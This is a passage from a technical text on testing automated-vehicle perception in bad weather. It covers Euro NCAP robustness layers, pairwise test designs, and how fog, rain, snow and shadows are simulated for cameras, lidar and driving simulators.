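The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which publishes safety ratings for car buyers, began scoring this kind of variation in January 2026. Its automatic braking tests had always taken place in good conditions. The *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) still requires a dry track, no rain or snow, visibility above 1 kilometre and no strong shadows for the standard tests. Laboratories may not drive towards or away from direct sun, or use a track where the car passes under a bridge. Palao, Schram and colleagues explain in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP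 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that manufacturers can tune a system to do well in such tests without making it reliable under small, realistic variations.

The remedy is a set of "robustness layers", each adding one kind of variation to a standard test. Some layers change how the other road user moves or let a human steer, while others make the scene harder to perceive.

| Layer | What Euro NCAP specifies | Evidence |
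|---|---|---|
| Speed of a crossing pedestrian | 3 km/h faster or 2 km/h slower | Track test |
| Night | 1 lux, for scenarios normally run in daylight | Field data; track test on request |
| Headlamp glare | A stopped oncoming car with dipped headlights, 1.5 to 2.5 metres beyond the pedestrian's path | Field data; track test on request |
| Low sun | No angle | Field data |
| Rain, fog, dirt, ice or moisture | No rate or visibility | Field data |

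Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) specifies the glare set-up and is just as exact about clutter. In one test, a street light pole 23 centimetres thick stands 2.5 metres from the car's centreline. There is nothing comparable for fog. Under Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026), the manufacturer describes its own road testing and supplies at least three clips, each 3 to 5 seconds long, for each type of road user it claims to detect in bad weather. The form has fields for the share of wet and snowy roads but none for rainfall or visibility, and manufacturers may leave out figures they consider commercially sensitive. Euro NCAP accepts some loss of performance if the function remains at least partly available and the manufacturer justifies the loss. This evidence can show that a company has tried its system in the rain, but outsiders can't tell from it how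 much rain the system can handle.

The incentive is also small. About 80 per cent of the score comes from the standard tests and only about 10 per cent from the layers. The test with a stationary car ahead is worth 1.5 points, of which Euro NCAP divides 0.15 among eight layers. A manufacturer that claims nothing for weather loses about 0.02 points on that test.

For the layers that need track tests, Euro NCAP picks one at random for each scenario and applies it to randomly chosen combinations of speed and impact position. Manufacturers must predict their results beforehand, and a result worse than predicted fails the layer. This makes it hard to tune a car to known tests. But Euro NCAP never tests two of these layers together, so it will miss any failure that occurs only when they are combined. Palao and colleagues write that from 2029 Euro NCAP aims to assess ranges of parameters across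 large combinations, with light and weather added later.

### A camera and a radar on the test track

In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues measured how the layers affect the sensors themselves. They fitted a saloon car with one production camera with built-in detection software and one long-range radar. Robots drove the car towards other vehicles, while satellite positioning accurate to about 2 centimetres provided the reference. For each distance band out to 150 metres, the team calculated how often each sensor reported the target and how far the reported position and speed were from the reference.

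The illumination layer, which simulated darkness, did the most damage, as the camera detected the target clearly less often and misjudged its distance and speed. No layer affected the radar much, as expected of a sensor that emits its own radio waves. Turning the target car at an angle also made the camera perform worse, although Euro NCAP classes heading as a test of decision and control. In the crossing scenario, usually neither sensor detected the target early enough to show the layers' effects.

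Perez and colleagues left out rain and fog because the protocol assigns them to field data. They conclude that manufacturers can mostly meet the new requirements by retuning control software instead of buying better sensors. That may be true of the layers they tested, but they also expect the weather layers to affect perception significantly. The study used only one sensor of each type, and its targets were vehicles. For a camera-only van that must detect pedestrians, the study is a good reason to test in the dark, but it provides no evidence about fog.

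The results seem to conflict with those of Palao and colleagues, who found that changes in the target's movement worsened performance more often than changes in the scene. But they scored whole cars, and the variations they list for four vehicles include traffic cones and dark clothing, not night or weather.

### Sixteen tests instead of 1,024

Suppose the van's testers settle on five factors, with four levels each.

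| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | 1,000 m | 200 m | 100 m | 50 m |
| Rainfall | None | 5 mm/h | 20 mm/h | 50 mm/h |
| Sun's height | 60° | 30° | 15° | 5° |
| Bridge shadow | None | Behind the pedestrian | Edge across the pedestrian | Covers the pedestrian |
| Water on windscreen | None | Thin film | A few drops | Many drops |

There are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Starting from a clear, dry scene and changing one factor at a time takes only 16 tests (1 + 5 × 3), but none of them combines two bad conditions.

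Pairwise testing makes much better use of the same number of tests. Five factors form ten pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of settings, for 160 in all. Each test covers ten of these combinations, so 16 tests can cover all 160 if none is repeated. The following design achieves this. Each cell is one test, and its three digits give the levels of sun, shadow and water.

| Visibility | No rain | 5 mm/h | 20 mm/h | 50 mm/h |
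|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 1-1-1 | 2-2-2 | 3-3-3 | 4-4-4 |
| 200 m | 2-3-4 | 1-4-3 | 4-1-2 | 3-2-1 |
| 100 m | 3-4-2 | 4-3-1 | 1-2-4 | 2-1-3 |
| 50 m | 4-2-3 | 3-1-4 | 2-4-1 | 1-3-2 |

There are ten ways to choose three factors and 64 combinations of settings for each choice, which makes 640 triples. Sixteen tests can cover at most 160 of them.

| Design | Tests | Pairs covered | Triples covered |
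|---|---|---|---|
| One change at a time | 16 | 44% | 16% |
| Every pair | 16 | 100% | 25% |
| Every triple | 64 | 100% | 100% |
| Every combination | 1,024 | 100% | 100% |

### When pairs are enough

Pairwise testing comes from ordinary software, where a bug often depends on one or two settings. If the van's detector fails whenever there are many drops on the windscreen and the sun is 5 degrees above the horizon, whatever the other conditions, one of the 16 tests will show it. This is guaranteed only if the failure happens every time and at the levels the testers chose. A detector that misses one pedestrian in ten under those conditions will probably pass a test with a single pedestrian, so each of the 16 tests needs many images.

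Failures caused by several small losses together are harder to catch. Fog at 50 metres' visibility leaves a pedestrian at 18 metres with 34 per cent of their contrast. Suppose glare from a low sun leaves 60 per cent of the remaining contrast, many drops leave half, and the detector needs 12 per cent of the original. Any two of these conditions leave at least 17 per cent, but all three leave only 10 per cent, and the detector misses the person. The design includes each pair of these settings but never all three together.

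One condition can also hide the effect of another. A shadow's edge under a low sun might make the detector report an object that isn't there. The design tests shadow with low sun only once, in a scene that also has rain and fog with 100 metres' visibility, where the edge would be faint. The error might never appear there, and the testers would still count the pair as covered.

Some of the 16 tests also combine conditions that are physically odd. One has 50 millimetres of rain per hour and a dry windscreen, and three have a distinct shadow in fog thick enough to remove most shadows. The testers can't just delete these tests, because each contains ten pairs of settings that occur in no other test. They have to declare which pairs are impossible and build a new design that excludes them, which may need more than 16 tests.

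The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association considers listing combinations of conditions insufficient by itself, so it groups conditions by their effect on the sensor. For its camera tests, it treats rain in the air and raindrops on the sensor cover as mutually exclusive, while acknowledging that they can occur together. This simplifies too far, because the two nearly always occur together on a van in a downpour. Combinations that occur naturally belong in the test plan even if no pairwise design includes them.

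Pairwise designs save the most when each test is expensive, as on a track. Testers working on a computer may not need a pairwise design. At 30 images per second, running 1,000 images through all 1,024 combinations of five factors takes about nine and a half hours. With ten factors, it takes more than a year, so testers have to settle for covering every three-way combination of settings or use early results to choose what to test next.

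## Simulating fog, rain, snow and shadow in camera images

The van's testers now have clear recordings of the town and a plan that lists fog densities, rain rates and sun heights. To run the plan on a computer, they need software that turns each clear picture into the one the camera would have taken under those conditions. The simplest programs use only the picture, while better ones also use the distance to every point in it, the camera's settings and, for shadows, the shapes of objects outside the frame.

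### The fog equation

Fog changes the light from a pedestrian in two ways. Its droplets scatter some of that light away before it reaches the camera, and they scatter daylight from the surroundings into the camera's view. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, added fog to clear street photographs with the standard equation for these effects:

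$$I(x)=J(x)\,t(x)+A\,\bigl(1-t(x)\bigr),\qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta d(x)}.$$

Here *x* is a pixel, *J(x)* is its brightness in clear air and *I(x)* is its brightness in fog. *A* is the atmospheric light, the brightness of fog so thick that nothing shows through. The transmission *t(x)* is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, *d(x)* is the distance from the camera to the object in metres, and *β* is the attenuation coefficient, which is larger in thicker fog.

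Visibility *V* is the distance at which *t* falls to 0.05. Solving *e*<sup>−βV</sup> = 0.05 gives *V* = ln 20 / *β*, or about 3.0/*β*. Meteorologists use the word fog only when visibility is below 1 kilometre, so *β* in fog is at least 0.003 per metre.

For fog with 50 metres' visibility, *β* is about 0.06 per metre. Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat stands in front of a pale wall. On a scale from 0 to 255 proportional to light intensity, the coat's brightness is 40, the wall's is 140 and the fog's is 220.

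| Distance | Light that gets through | Coat | Wall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 100% | 40 | 140 | 100 |
| 20 m | 30% | 166 | 196 | 30 |
| 50 m | 5% | 211 | 216 | 5 |
| 100 m | 0.25% | 219.6 | 219.8 | 0.25 |

The fog adds the same amount of light to coat and wall, so the difference between them shrinks in proportion to *t*. At 100 metres both values round to 220, and the pedestrian disappears from the file. (Most image files store brightness on a curved scale, not in proportion to light, so software should convert the values before applying the equation and convert them back afterwards.)

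### Where the distances come from

The arithmetic is easy, but it requires distances, which an ordinary photograph doesn't record. Sakaridis and colleagues worked with Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes taken with two cameras side by side. Stereo matching of the two images of each scene gave a distance map with large holes and many errors.

To repair it, they first discarded points whose colours in the two images disagreed, then divided each picture into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour. They fitted a flat surface to each patch in which at least 60 per cent of the points had a usable distance. They gave each remaining patch the surface of a reliable patch close to it in colour and position. They then computed *t* for every pixel and smoothed the result along the edges in the colour image.

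Errors in this map can look like failures of the detector. In fog with 50 metres' visibility, an error of 5 metres in distance changes the transmission by about a third. If the map assigns the edge of a pedestrian 18 metres away the distance of a wall at 40 metres, that edge keeps 9 per cent of its light instead of 34 per cent. The person's outline fades, and the detector may miss someone it would have found in real fog.

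Later work tried to clean up these edges. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data for Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding* (2019) used labels marking object boundaries, and its foggy images generally preserve the edges between near and far objects better. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) applied the same equation to computer-generated streets, where the distances are exact and the holes don't occur. However, a detector may respond differently to a computer-generated street than to a photograph.

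*SynFog* (2024) also starts from computer-generated scenes and simulates the whole imaging process, including the sensor's raw data. This matters because a camera adds electronic noise after the light has passed through the fog. Applying the equation to a finished photograph reduces this noise along with the object's light, so distant parts of the scene have unnaturally little noise.

Testers who have only single photographs can use a model that estimates depth. In *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) altered 1,280 images twice, once with true distances and once with estimated ones. A vision model's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.79. This is good enough for comparing models, but it doesn't show that the estimates are right in metres, which testers need to convert *β* into visibility. A thickness setting with no physical unit can't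 be converted into visibility either. In *On the Susceptibility of Deep Neural Networks to Natural Perturbations*, Ozdag, Raj and colleagues combined fog density and the settings of their distance calculation into a single factor. They found foggy images that changed a classifier's answer from "car" to "parking meter" or "fountain".

They also varied *A*. The fog that changed the model's answer while altering the picture least was white for some pictures and grey for others, so testers should vary the fog's brightness as well as its thickness.

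The equation has limits even when the distances are exact. Using a single value of *A* is reasonable only by day, because at night the fog glows around lamps and headlights. A single value of *β* describes uniform fog, so to simulate a fog bank the software has to add up *β* along the line of sight. If the bank begins 10 metres ahead of the van, a pedestrian at 18 metres is behind only 8 metres of fog and keeps 62 per cent of their contrast.

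### Fog that ignores distance

The best-known weather simulations in machine learning do not use distance. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which tests image classifiers on photographs of everyday objects altered by 15 corruptions, including fog, snow and frost, at five levels of severity. YAMLE, a machine learning library, includes an adapted copy of the code.

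The fog recipe generates a random cloudy pattern *P*, with values from 0 to 1, by the diamond-square algorithm, which game designers use for landscapes. It multiplies the pattern by a strength *c*, adds it to the picture and scales the sum back down. If the brightest pixel in the original has the value 1, the result is

$$I(x)=\frac{1}{1+c}\,J(x)+\frac{c}{1+c}\,P(x).$$

This is the fog equation with a constant transmission of 1/(1 + *c*) and a random pattern in place of *A*. For full-sized images, *c* ranges from 1.5 to 3, which reduces the contrast of objects to 40, 33, 29, 29 and 25 per cent of the original at levels 1 to 5. Levels 3 and 4 differ only in how rough the pattern is.

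For a pedestrian at the van's stopping distance of 18 metres, these five levels correspond to visibilities between 59 and 39 metres, all below the 100 metres that the van's ODD requires, so ImageNet-C's fog would not test the detector in light fog. For a car 60 metres away, the same levels correspond to 196 to 130 metres. Daylight fog makes a dark coat brighter, but this recipe can make it darker where *P* is close to zero. The pattern's patches also have edges, which a detector could mistake for something solid.

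None of this matters much when ImageNet-C is used for its purpose, comparing classifiers on photographs that mostly show one main object, but the benchmark is a poor way to measure how far away a detector can detect objects.

NRTK's haze module falls between these two approaches. According to NRTK's *Demonstrating Fog/Haze Perturbations*, it takes a strength factor, a sky colour and a depth map with values from 0 to 1. If the user supplies only the factor, the module treats everything as equally far away and uses the picture's average colour for the sky, so the output is just a lower-contrast version of the input. The demonstration's depth map is a gradient from 1.0 at the top of the picture to 0.2 at the bottom. This approximates a flat road fairly well, but it puts more fog in front of a pedestrian's head than in front of their feet.

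To relate the factor to visibility, testers need to know what distance a depth of 1.0 stands for. If the module uses the exponential formula above and 1.0 stands for 100 metres, a visibility of 50 metres requires a factor of 6, but the demonstration only goes up to 4.

It ran a detector on one aerial photograph at 30 strengths and scored the results against the detector's output on the clear picture. The score fell almost steadily and reached zero at a strength factor of about 2.5. NRTK attributes the better results for nearby objects to the depth map. In the published code, however, only the sample pictures use the depth map, and the loop that tests the detector passes only the factor. Size is the likelier explanation, because nearby objects also look bigger and medium-sized objects held up better than small ones.

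NRTK recommends the module for early screening. NRTK's *Validation and Trust* (2026) reports that the developers had verified the algorithms by February 2026 but were still collecting real degraded images for comparison. It calls the simulations "indicative rather than authoritative" and says they cannot serve as the only evidence for a model or as a basis for certification.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tested object detectors on 15 flat corruptions, which ignore distance, and ten that take depth into account, and found a very strong correlation between the average results on the two sets. It concludes that researchers can usually skip the depth-based versions, which take more computation, unless they are studying fog in particular. Kar and colleagues compared individual corruptions and found that errors from the flat and depth-based versions were only weakly related, with an average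 correlation of 0.30, though the flat corruptions correlated hardly better with one another (0.32). The two results are compatible. Flat fog may be good enough for choosing between two detectors, but the van's testers need distances to find the visibility at which a detector starts to miss people.

### Rain in the air

Rain has at least four separate effects on a picture, and most simulators reproduce one or two.

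| Effect | Change to the picture | What the software needs besides the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Falling streaks | Short blurred lines close to the camera | Drop sizes and speeds, exposure time, the van's speed, light from all directions |
| Distant veil | Contrast that falls with distance | Rain rate, distances |
| Drops on the lens or windscreen | Bent and blurred patches | Drop shapes, position of the glass, focus, a view wider than the camera's |
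| Wet road | Reflections, darker asphalt, splashes | Shape and material of every surface |

*Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (Halder, Lalonde and de Charette, 2019) simulates the streaks and the veil that rain adds to an image. Its software takes a clear picture, a distance map and a rain rate in millimetres per hour.

The rain rate determines how many drops of each size are in the air. Halder and colleagues used measurements from Ottawa that Marshall and Palmer published in 1948. In the usual form of that distribution, the number of drops per cubic metre, for each millimetre of diameter *D*, is

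$$N(D)=8000\,e^{-\Lambda D},\qquad \Lambda=4.1\,R^{-0.21},$$

where *R* is the rain rate. A cubic metre of air contains about 150 drops wider than 1 millimetre at 5 mm/h and about 730 at 50 mm/h. Drops wider than 3 millimetres increase far more, from 0.4 to 20. Heavy rain therefore has a larger share of big drops, and a simulator that just draws more copies of the same streak gets it wrong.

Most drops are too small or too far away to cover a whole pixel. For the camera behind the KITTI street scenes, Halder and colleagues calculated that only 1.24 per cent of drops do so at 50 mm/h. They treated the rest as a thin fog with the transmission

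$$t=e^{-0.312\,R^{0.67}d}.$$

The paper gives no unit for *d*, but it must be kilometres, because if it were metres, even drizzle would hide a pedestrian 18 metres away. At 50 mm/h the formula gives a visibility of about 700 metres, and the pedestrian loses only 7 per cent of their contrast. Even at 200 mm/h the visibility is about 280 metres. The van's 100-metre visibility limit would never keep it off the road in a downpour, so its ODD needs a separate limit for rain.

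The software draws the nearer drops one at a time, using a physical simulation that calculates where each drop starts and ends while the shutter is open. The fastest drops fall at about 10 metres per second, so they cover 2 centimetres during KITTI's exposure of 2 milliseconds and 5 centimetres in 5 milliseconds. The simulation also includes the car's movement, which tilts the streaks. For each drop, the software picks the best match from a library of 20 computer-generated streaks, each with ten variations for the way drops wobble, and stretches it to fit.

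The brightness of a streak depends on light that the camera doesn't record, because a drop has a field of view of 165 degrees, compared with 70 to 100 degrees for a typical camera. Halder and colleagues estimated the missing surroundings from the picture itself. They identify this as the method's main weakness, because the estimate can be wrong when the picture shows very little sky or a lot of it. The software then blurs each streak according to the camera's focus, blends it into the picture and restores the picture's original average brightness, as a camera's automatic exposure would. In real bad weather, a camera that compensates for poor light may also produce a noisier picture, but none of these steps adds that noise.

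Thirty-five people rated how realistic the images looked on a scale from 0 to 1. Real photographs of rain averaged 0.78, the new images 0.57 and the best of three earlier methods 0.41. These ratings are only indirect evidence, though, because a detector may depend on details that people don't notice.

A test on real rain is more informative. A detector that scored 19.5 per cent on clear images from another driving dataset scored 10.1 per cent on rainy ones. Training it further on the simulated rain raised the rainy score to 11.6 per cent. The simulated rain evidently resembles real rain in some way, but the training recovered only 1.5 of the 9.4 points lost. The remaining gap may come partly from differences between the datasets and partly from what the simulation leaves out.

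### Wet roads and wet glass

Halder and colleagues do not simulate wet surfaces or splashes, which they say would require the position and material of every surface. A wet road can reflect a pedestrian's legs or stretch a headlamp into a long bright stripe. These effects may cause false detections as well as missed ones, and images that only add rain streaks over dry asphalt cannot reveal those errors.

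In *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020) used a generative model to give clear pictures the missing wet, gloomy look, then drew physically simulated streaks on top. Only the streaks corresponded to a known rain rate in millimetres per hour, so increasing the rate adds streaks without necessarily deepening the puddles.

Drops on the windscreen also affect images from the van's camera, which sits behind the glass. NRTK has a function to simulate them. NRTK's *Environment Perturbers* lists the function's settings, including the number and size of the drops, the strength of the blur, the camera's focal lengths and the refractive indices of air and water. The refractive indices determine how much light bends as it enters a drop. But a drop on the glass, like a falling one, can show parts of the street that are outside the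 camera's picture, and software that starts from a single photograph has to estimate what is there.

ImageNet-C has a cruder version called "spatter", which makes blobs from blurred random noise and colours them, without simulating how drops bend light. The blobs are pale turquoise water at levels 1 to 3 and brown mud at levels 4 and 5. A detector that fails only at levels 4 and 5 may therefore handle water well but not mud, and a single score for all five levels would hide this.

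A drop can also cover the same part of the picture for seconds, until the wiper passes or the wind moves it, whereas a streak of falling rain is gone by the next frame. Placing new drops at random in every frame makes the task too easy for any system that combines frames, because a pedestrian hidden in one frame will probably be visible in the next.

### Snow in the air, on the ground and on the camera

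ImageNet-C's snow recipe imitates falling flakes. It fills a layer with random grey values, enlarges it, deletes everything below a threshold and smears the remaining specks in one direction to form streaks. It then adds this layer and an upside-down copy of it to the picture.

The recipe also makes the whole picture paler. At level 5, before adding any flakes, the code raises a black pixel to 23 per cent of full brightness and a mid-grey one to 84 per cent, and it turns anything much lighter white. The result looks a little like the flat light of a snowy day, but the code whitens the pedestrian's coat as much as the pavement.

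Between levels 4 and 5, the code keeps the same threshold but makes the specks smaller, smears them more and washes out the picture further, so the levels are not a scale of snowfall.

Copies of the code can also differ. YAMLE replaced the original routine for smearing the flakes. Its version turns a vertical line by 45 to 135 degrees, so most of the flakes streak sideways. Two teams could therefore both report results on "ImageNet-C snow" after testing on visibly different images.

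For the van, the missing distances matter more than the angle. Real flakes near the lens look large and blurred, while distant ones merge into a haze that hides far objects more than near ones. Snowflakes fall at roughly 1 metre per second, but a van travelling at 40 km/h drives into them at about 11 metres per second, so in its camera images the flakes appear to spread outwards from the middle. ImageNet-C's parallel streaks suit a stationary camera, such as one on a building.

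*RobustSpring* (2025), a benchmark for methods that estimate motion and depth, moves snow and rain particles through the three-dimensional scene. Each particle follows a path from frame to frame and appears in the correct place for both the left and the right camera. Frost sits on the lens, so the benchmark gives each camera its own frost pattern, which persists over time. A test for a system with several cameras needs both consistent particles and separate frost patterns. If the same frost covers the same pixels in both cameras, the second camera loses its main benefit.

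None of these recipes produces snow on the ground, which changes the scene itself. It hides kerbs and lane markings, and it can make pedestrians easier or harder to find depending on their clothing. A dark coat stands out much better against snow than against wet asphalt. To add ground snow to a photograph, software would have to identify which surfaces are roughly level and open to the sky, then repaint them and the light they reflect. Testers usually get snow-covered streets from a driving simulator or a generative model instead.

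The ImageNet-C corruption closest to snow or ice on the camera is frost, which overlays a random section of a photograph of ice crystals. The code lists six such photographs but only picks from the first five. At level 5, it adds 75 per cent of the ice picture's brightness to 60 per cent of the original's, so some of the scene shows through everywhere except where the sum exceeds the maximum pixel value. A lump of slush on the glass, however, completely blocks the view behind it and builds up over minutes. The testers therefore need a sequence in which the blockage grows to test whether the van warns that its camera has degraded.

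### Painting a shadow or casting one

The quickest way to simulate a shadow is to darken part of the picture. Albumentations, a software library for altering training images, draws a polygon and multiplies every pixel inside it by 1 − *a*, where *a* is the shadow's intensity. By default, it puts one or two five-sided shadows in the lower half of the picture, with *a* = 0.5. Another function darkens the picture with a random cloudy pattern, made with the same algorithm as ImageNet-C's fog.

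The default darkness is more realistic than it looks. On the usual curved brightness scale, halving a pixel's value means cutting the light to about 22 per cent. In a real shadow the direct sunlight is gone but light from the sky remains, so the share of light left on the road is

$$k=\frac{E_{\text{sky}}}{E_{\text{sun}}+E_{\text{sky}}}.$$

If the sun contributes 80,000 lux and the sky 20,000, *k* is 0.2, close to the library's default. That value makes the shadow under the van's railway bridge too bright. If the bridge blocks the sun and three-quarters of the sky, only 5,000 lux remains, and *k* is 0.05. Skylight on a clear day is also bluer than sunlight, so real shadows have a blue tint. A polygon that darkens all colours equally does not reproduce that tint.

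The bigger problem is that a polygon's shape and position don depend on the objects in the scene. It can run across the road and up a pedestrian's body without bending at their feet, or darken an area that was already in shade. To cast a shadow properly, software needs the sun's direction and a three-dimensional model of the scene. It follows a line from each visible point towards the sun. If something blocks the line, the software removes the direct sunlight from that point and keeps the skylight.

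The bridge's shadow can fall well away from the bridge. At noon in late December at 50 degrees north, the sun is 17 degrees high, and a bridge edge 5 metres above the road casts its shadow 16 metres to the north. That is almost the van's stopping distance. In winter, the dangerous place for a pedestrian may therefore be well beyond the bridge, and testers who paint a dark polygon beneath the bridge will not test that part of the road.

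The edges of a cast shadow also vary in sharpness. The sun is a disc about half a degree wide, so near the edge of a shadow the object hides only part of the sun. The width of this partly lit strip is about 1 per cent of the distance the light has travelled from the object, and the strip is wider still on the ground if the sun is low. A pedestrian's shadow is sharp at the shoes, but in late December its edge is about 20 centimetres wide at the head. The shadow of a 20-metre building then has an edge about 2 metres wide at the top. Software can reproduce this variation by following several lines from each point to different parts of the sun's disc, but not by blurring the whole outline of a polygon by the same amount.

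Kar and colleagues cast shadows with Blender, a 3D graphics program. They placed a light at random positions outside the camera's view and computed how it would light a 3D model of the scene. The shadows fit the shapes in the picture, but the light does not follow the sun's path, and most of their test scenes were indoors. The method also needs a full model of the scene, because a distance map covers only what the camera can see. A distance map would miss the van's bridge if it is above the frame, or the building that shades the crossing if it is behind the van.

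Real photographs add another difficulty because they already contain sunlight and shadows. Software has to remove these before simulating a different sun position, or the image will have two sets of shadows pointing in different directions. Photographs taken under an overcast sky avoid this problem, but the software must then add sunlight to everything that should not be in shade.

Shadow and fog also depend on each other. In Autodesk's *Haze-Driven Sky Model*, part of a commercial 3D graphics program, a single haze setting from 0 to 15 controls the sky's colour, the strength of sunlight, the softness of shadows and the fading of distant objects. The scale has no physical unit, but linking the effects prevents mismatches between them, which can easily occur when separate functions simulate each one.

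NRTK warns that applying effects one after another may not reproduce conditions that occur together. The order of the steps also matters and should follow the path of the light: shadows and wet or snowy surfaces first, then fog and falling drops, then water on the glass, and finally the sensor's noise. Suppose the pale wall from the fog example is 50 metres away, and a shadow cuts its light to a fifth. If the software applies the shadow before the fog, the wall's brightness falls from 216 to 210, a change that is hard to see. If it applies the shadow afterwards, it also darkens the 50 metres of bright fog in front of the wall, and the brightness drops to 43. No camera could record such a dark patch in that fog, so if the detector reports an obstacle there, testers can't use the result to judge the van.

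## Reproducing weather in driving simulators, generated video and rain chambers

An edited photograph shows what one camera might record at one moment. Testers can use it to check the van's detector, but it doesn't include lidar or radar data, changes between frames, or what the van does after the detector makes a mistake.

In *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) added fog, low light, rain, falling snow and ground snow to 7,481 KITTI street photographs. They applied each condition at nine strengths and in many combinations, and kept the original vehicle labels. In fog with about 100 metres' visibility and the dimmest light, the detector that had done best on clear images came last of three. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed and false detections, was 0.643, against 0.663 and 0.667 for the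 others. This result could change which detector a company buys, but it doesn't show whether a vehicle using that detector would stop.

A detector that misses a pedestrian in nine frames out of ninety gets the same F1 score whether the misses are scattered or consecutive. Scattered misses may do no harm, because tracking software can carry the pedestrian's position over from one frame to the next. But if all nine come together, at 30 frames per second, just as the pedestrian comes within the van's stopping distance of 18 metres, the van loses 0.3 seconds, travels another 3.3 metres before braking and hits the pedestrian at about 20 km/h.

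### Fog, snow and rain in lidar and radar

A lidar sends out a pulse of laser light and works out the distance from the time the echo takes. Fog weakens the pulse on the way out and again on the way back. Yan, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Models*, calculate the weakened echo as

$$i_{\text{hard}}=i\,e^{-2\alpha d},$$

where *i* is the echo's strength in clear air, *d* is the distance to the object and *α* is the attenuation coefficient. If fog weakens laser light about as much as visible light, *α* is 0.06 per metre at 50 metres' visibility. The echo from a pedestrian 18 metres away then keeps 12 per cent of its strength, whereas the pedestrian's contrast in the camera image, which depends on a single trip through the fog, falls to 34 per cent. The lidar may still find the pedestrian, provided the echo stands out from the sensor's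 noise and from the fog itself.

The fog also sends some of the light straight back. For each beam, the simulation calculates the strongest echo from the fog and compares it with the weakened echo from the object. If the fog's echo is stronger, the simulation moves the point to where that echo came from. Otherwise it leaves the point in place and reduces its strength. A single beam can therefore remove a point from the pedestrian and put a false one in the air in front of the van.

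These false points cluster around the sensor, mostly in directions where the beam meets nothing solid at moderate range. A van in a narrow street would get fewer of them than one crossing an open square. In snow, the false points are spread more evenly because Yan and colleagues treat snowflakes as separate opaque particles. They also include the film of water on the ground, which reflects more of the light away as a mirror would.

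One study tested 11 models that assign a class to every lidar point. Models that first flatten the points into a picture were vulnerable to fog, while those that work on the points directly were more robust to the weather. This result is useful for choosing a type of model, but the three fog levels can't be converted into visibility because they set only how much light the fog sends back. The software picks the attenuation separately for each scan, at random from six values that include zero, so a scan with "heavy" fog may have no attenuation. In real fog, the same droplets cause both effects. The software also never deletes a point, whereas a real lidar reports nothing if the echo is too weak.

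Radar is usually less affected because its waves are much longer. Car radars commonly work at 77 GHz, a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. Fog droplets are typically about a hundredth of a millimetre wide and hardly disturb such waves, but raindrops are closer to the wavelength in size and scatter more of the signal. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, conclude from earlier studies that rain generally affects radar less than cameras and lidar, although drops still weaken the signal and produce false echoes. A simulation of rain in the air leaves out the film of water on the radar's cover, which the Japanese matrices list as a large effect.

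### Weather in a driving simulator

A driving simulator renders the street and everything in it, so testers can change the weather without changing the traffic. CARLA, an open-source simulator that runs on a game engine, has settings for cloud, rain, puddles, wetness, wind, fog and the position of the sun. Most run from 0 to 100 and have no physical unit. The 57.14 per cent fog density mentioned earlier is a value on this kind of scale. To convert a fog density into visibility, testers can put black-and-white boards at known distances in the simulated street and find the distance at which their contrast drops to 5 per cent.

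In the widely used 0.9 versions of CARLA, the weather settings change only what the cameras record. Heavy rain does not make the road slippery unless testers also reduce the tyres' grip, and fog does not affect the lidar, which has a separate setting for how much its signal weakens with distance. If testers turn up only the fog, a system with both sensors gets a poor camera image but lidar data unaffected by the fog. It may well pass, but this would be weak evidence that it can handle real fog, which degrades both.

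The main reason to use a simulator is to run closed-loop tests, in which the system's actions change what its sensors receive next. The simulator renders a view, the driving software sets the steering and braking, and the simulator moves the vehicle and renders the next view from its new position. Some errors correct themselves in this loop. If a van brakes late, the pedestrian ahead appears larger in the next frame and the detector may recover. Other errors grow, for example when a car drifts towards the kerb and its camera records views unlike any in the software's training data.

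In *A Causal Probabilistic Framework for Perception-Informed Closed-Loop Simulation of Autonomous Driving*, Fei, Johansson and colleagues (2026) consider rendering every frame too computationally demanding for the huge number of variations that regulators and rating bodies now expect. The usual alternative needs less computing because it skips the images and gives the planning software a perfect list of the objects in view, but this removes the errors the testers are looking for.

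### Injecting the error instead of the weather

Fei and colleagues, who work mainly at Volvo Cars and the Dutch research institute TNO, use a simulator that needs little computing power and add errors to its object list. The errors come from a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. The team built the network from physics and engineering assumptions rather than recordings of a real detector.

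One chain in the network starts with the contrast between a vehicle and its background, then subtracts the contrast lost to fog over the distance, to drops and scratches on the lens, and to camera noise in poor light. In the model, a contrast-to-noise ratio below 3 is too low for detection, and a ratio above 6 is normally enough. A second chain deals with blur, which makes a vehicle look larger or smaller than it is and so shifts its estimated distance. At each time step, the software reads the weather and the positions of the vehicles, calculates the probability of each error, and randomly removes or alters objects in the list before the driving software receives it.

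The team ran a driver-assistance function through three scenarios. In the first, the car approached a stationary vehicle in darkness. The target repeatedly disappeared from the list, but the car slowed down almost exactly as it did with perfect sensing. In the second, the car followed a moving vehicle through fog and rain. The target's size and distance fluctuated, and it briefly vanished at times. The car's speed stayed almost the same, but its acceleration became noisy. Only the third scenario, which had no bad weather, produced a clearly wrong reaction. When a car ahead changed lanes, the model merged it with the vehicle in front of it, and the test car braked unnecessarily.

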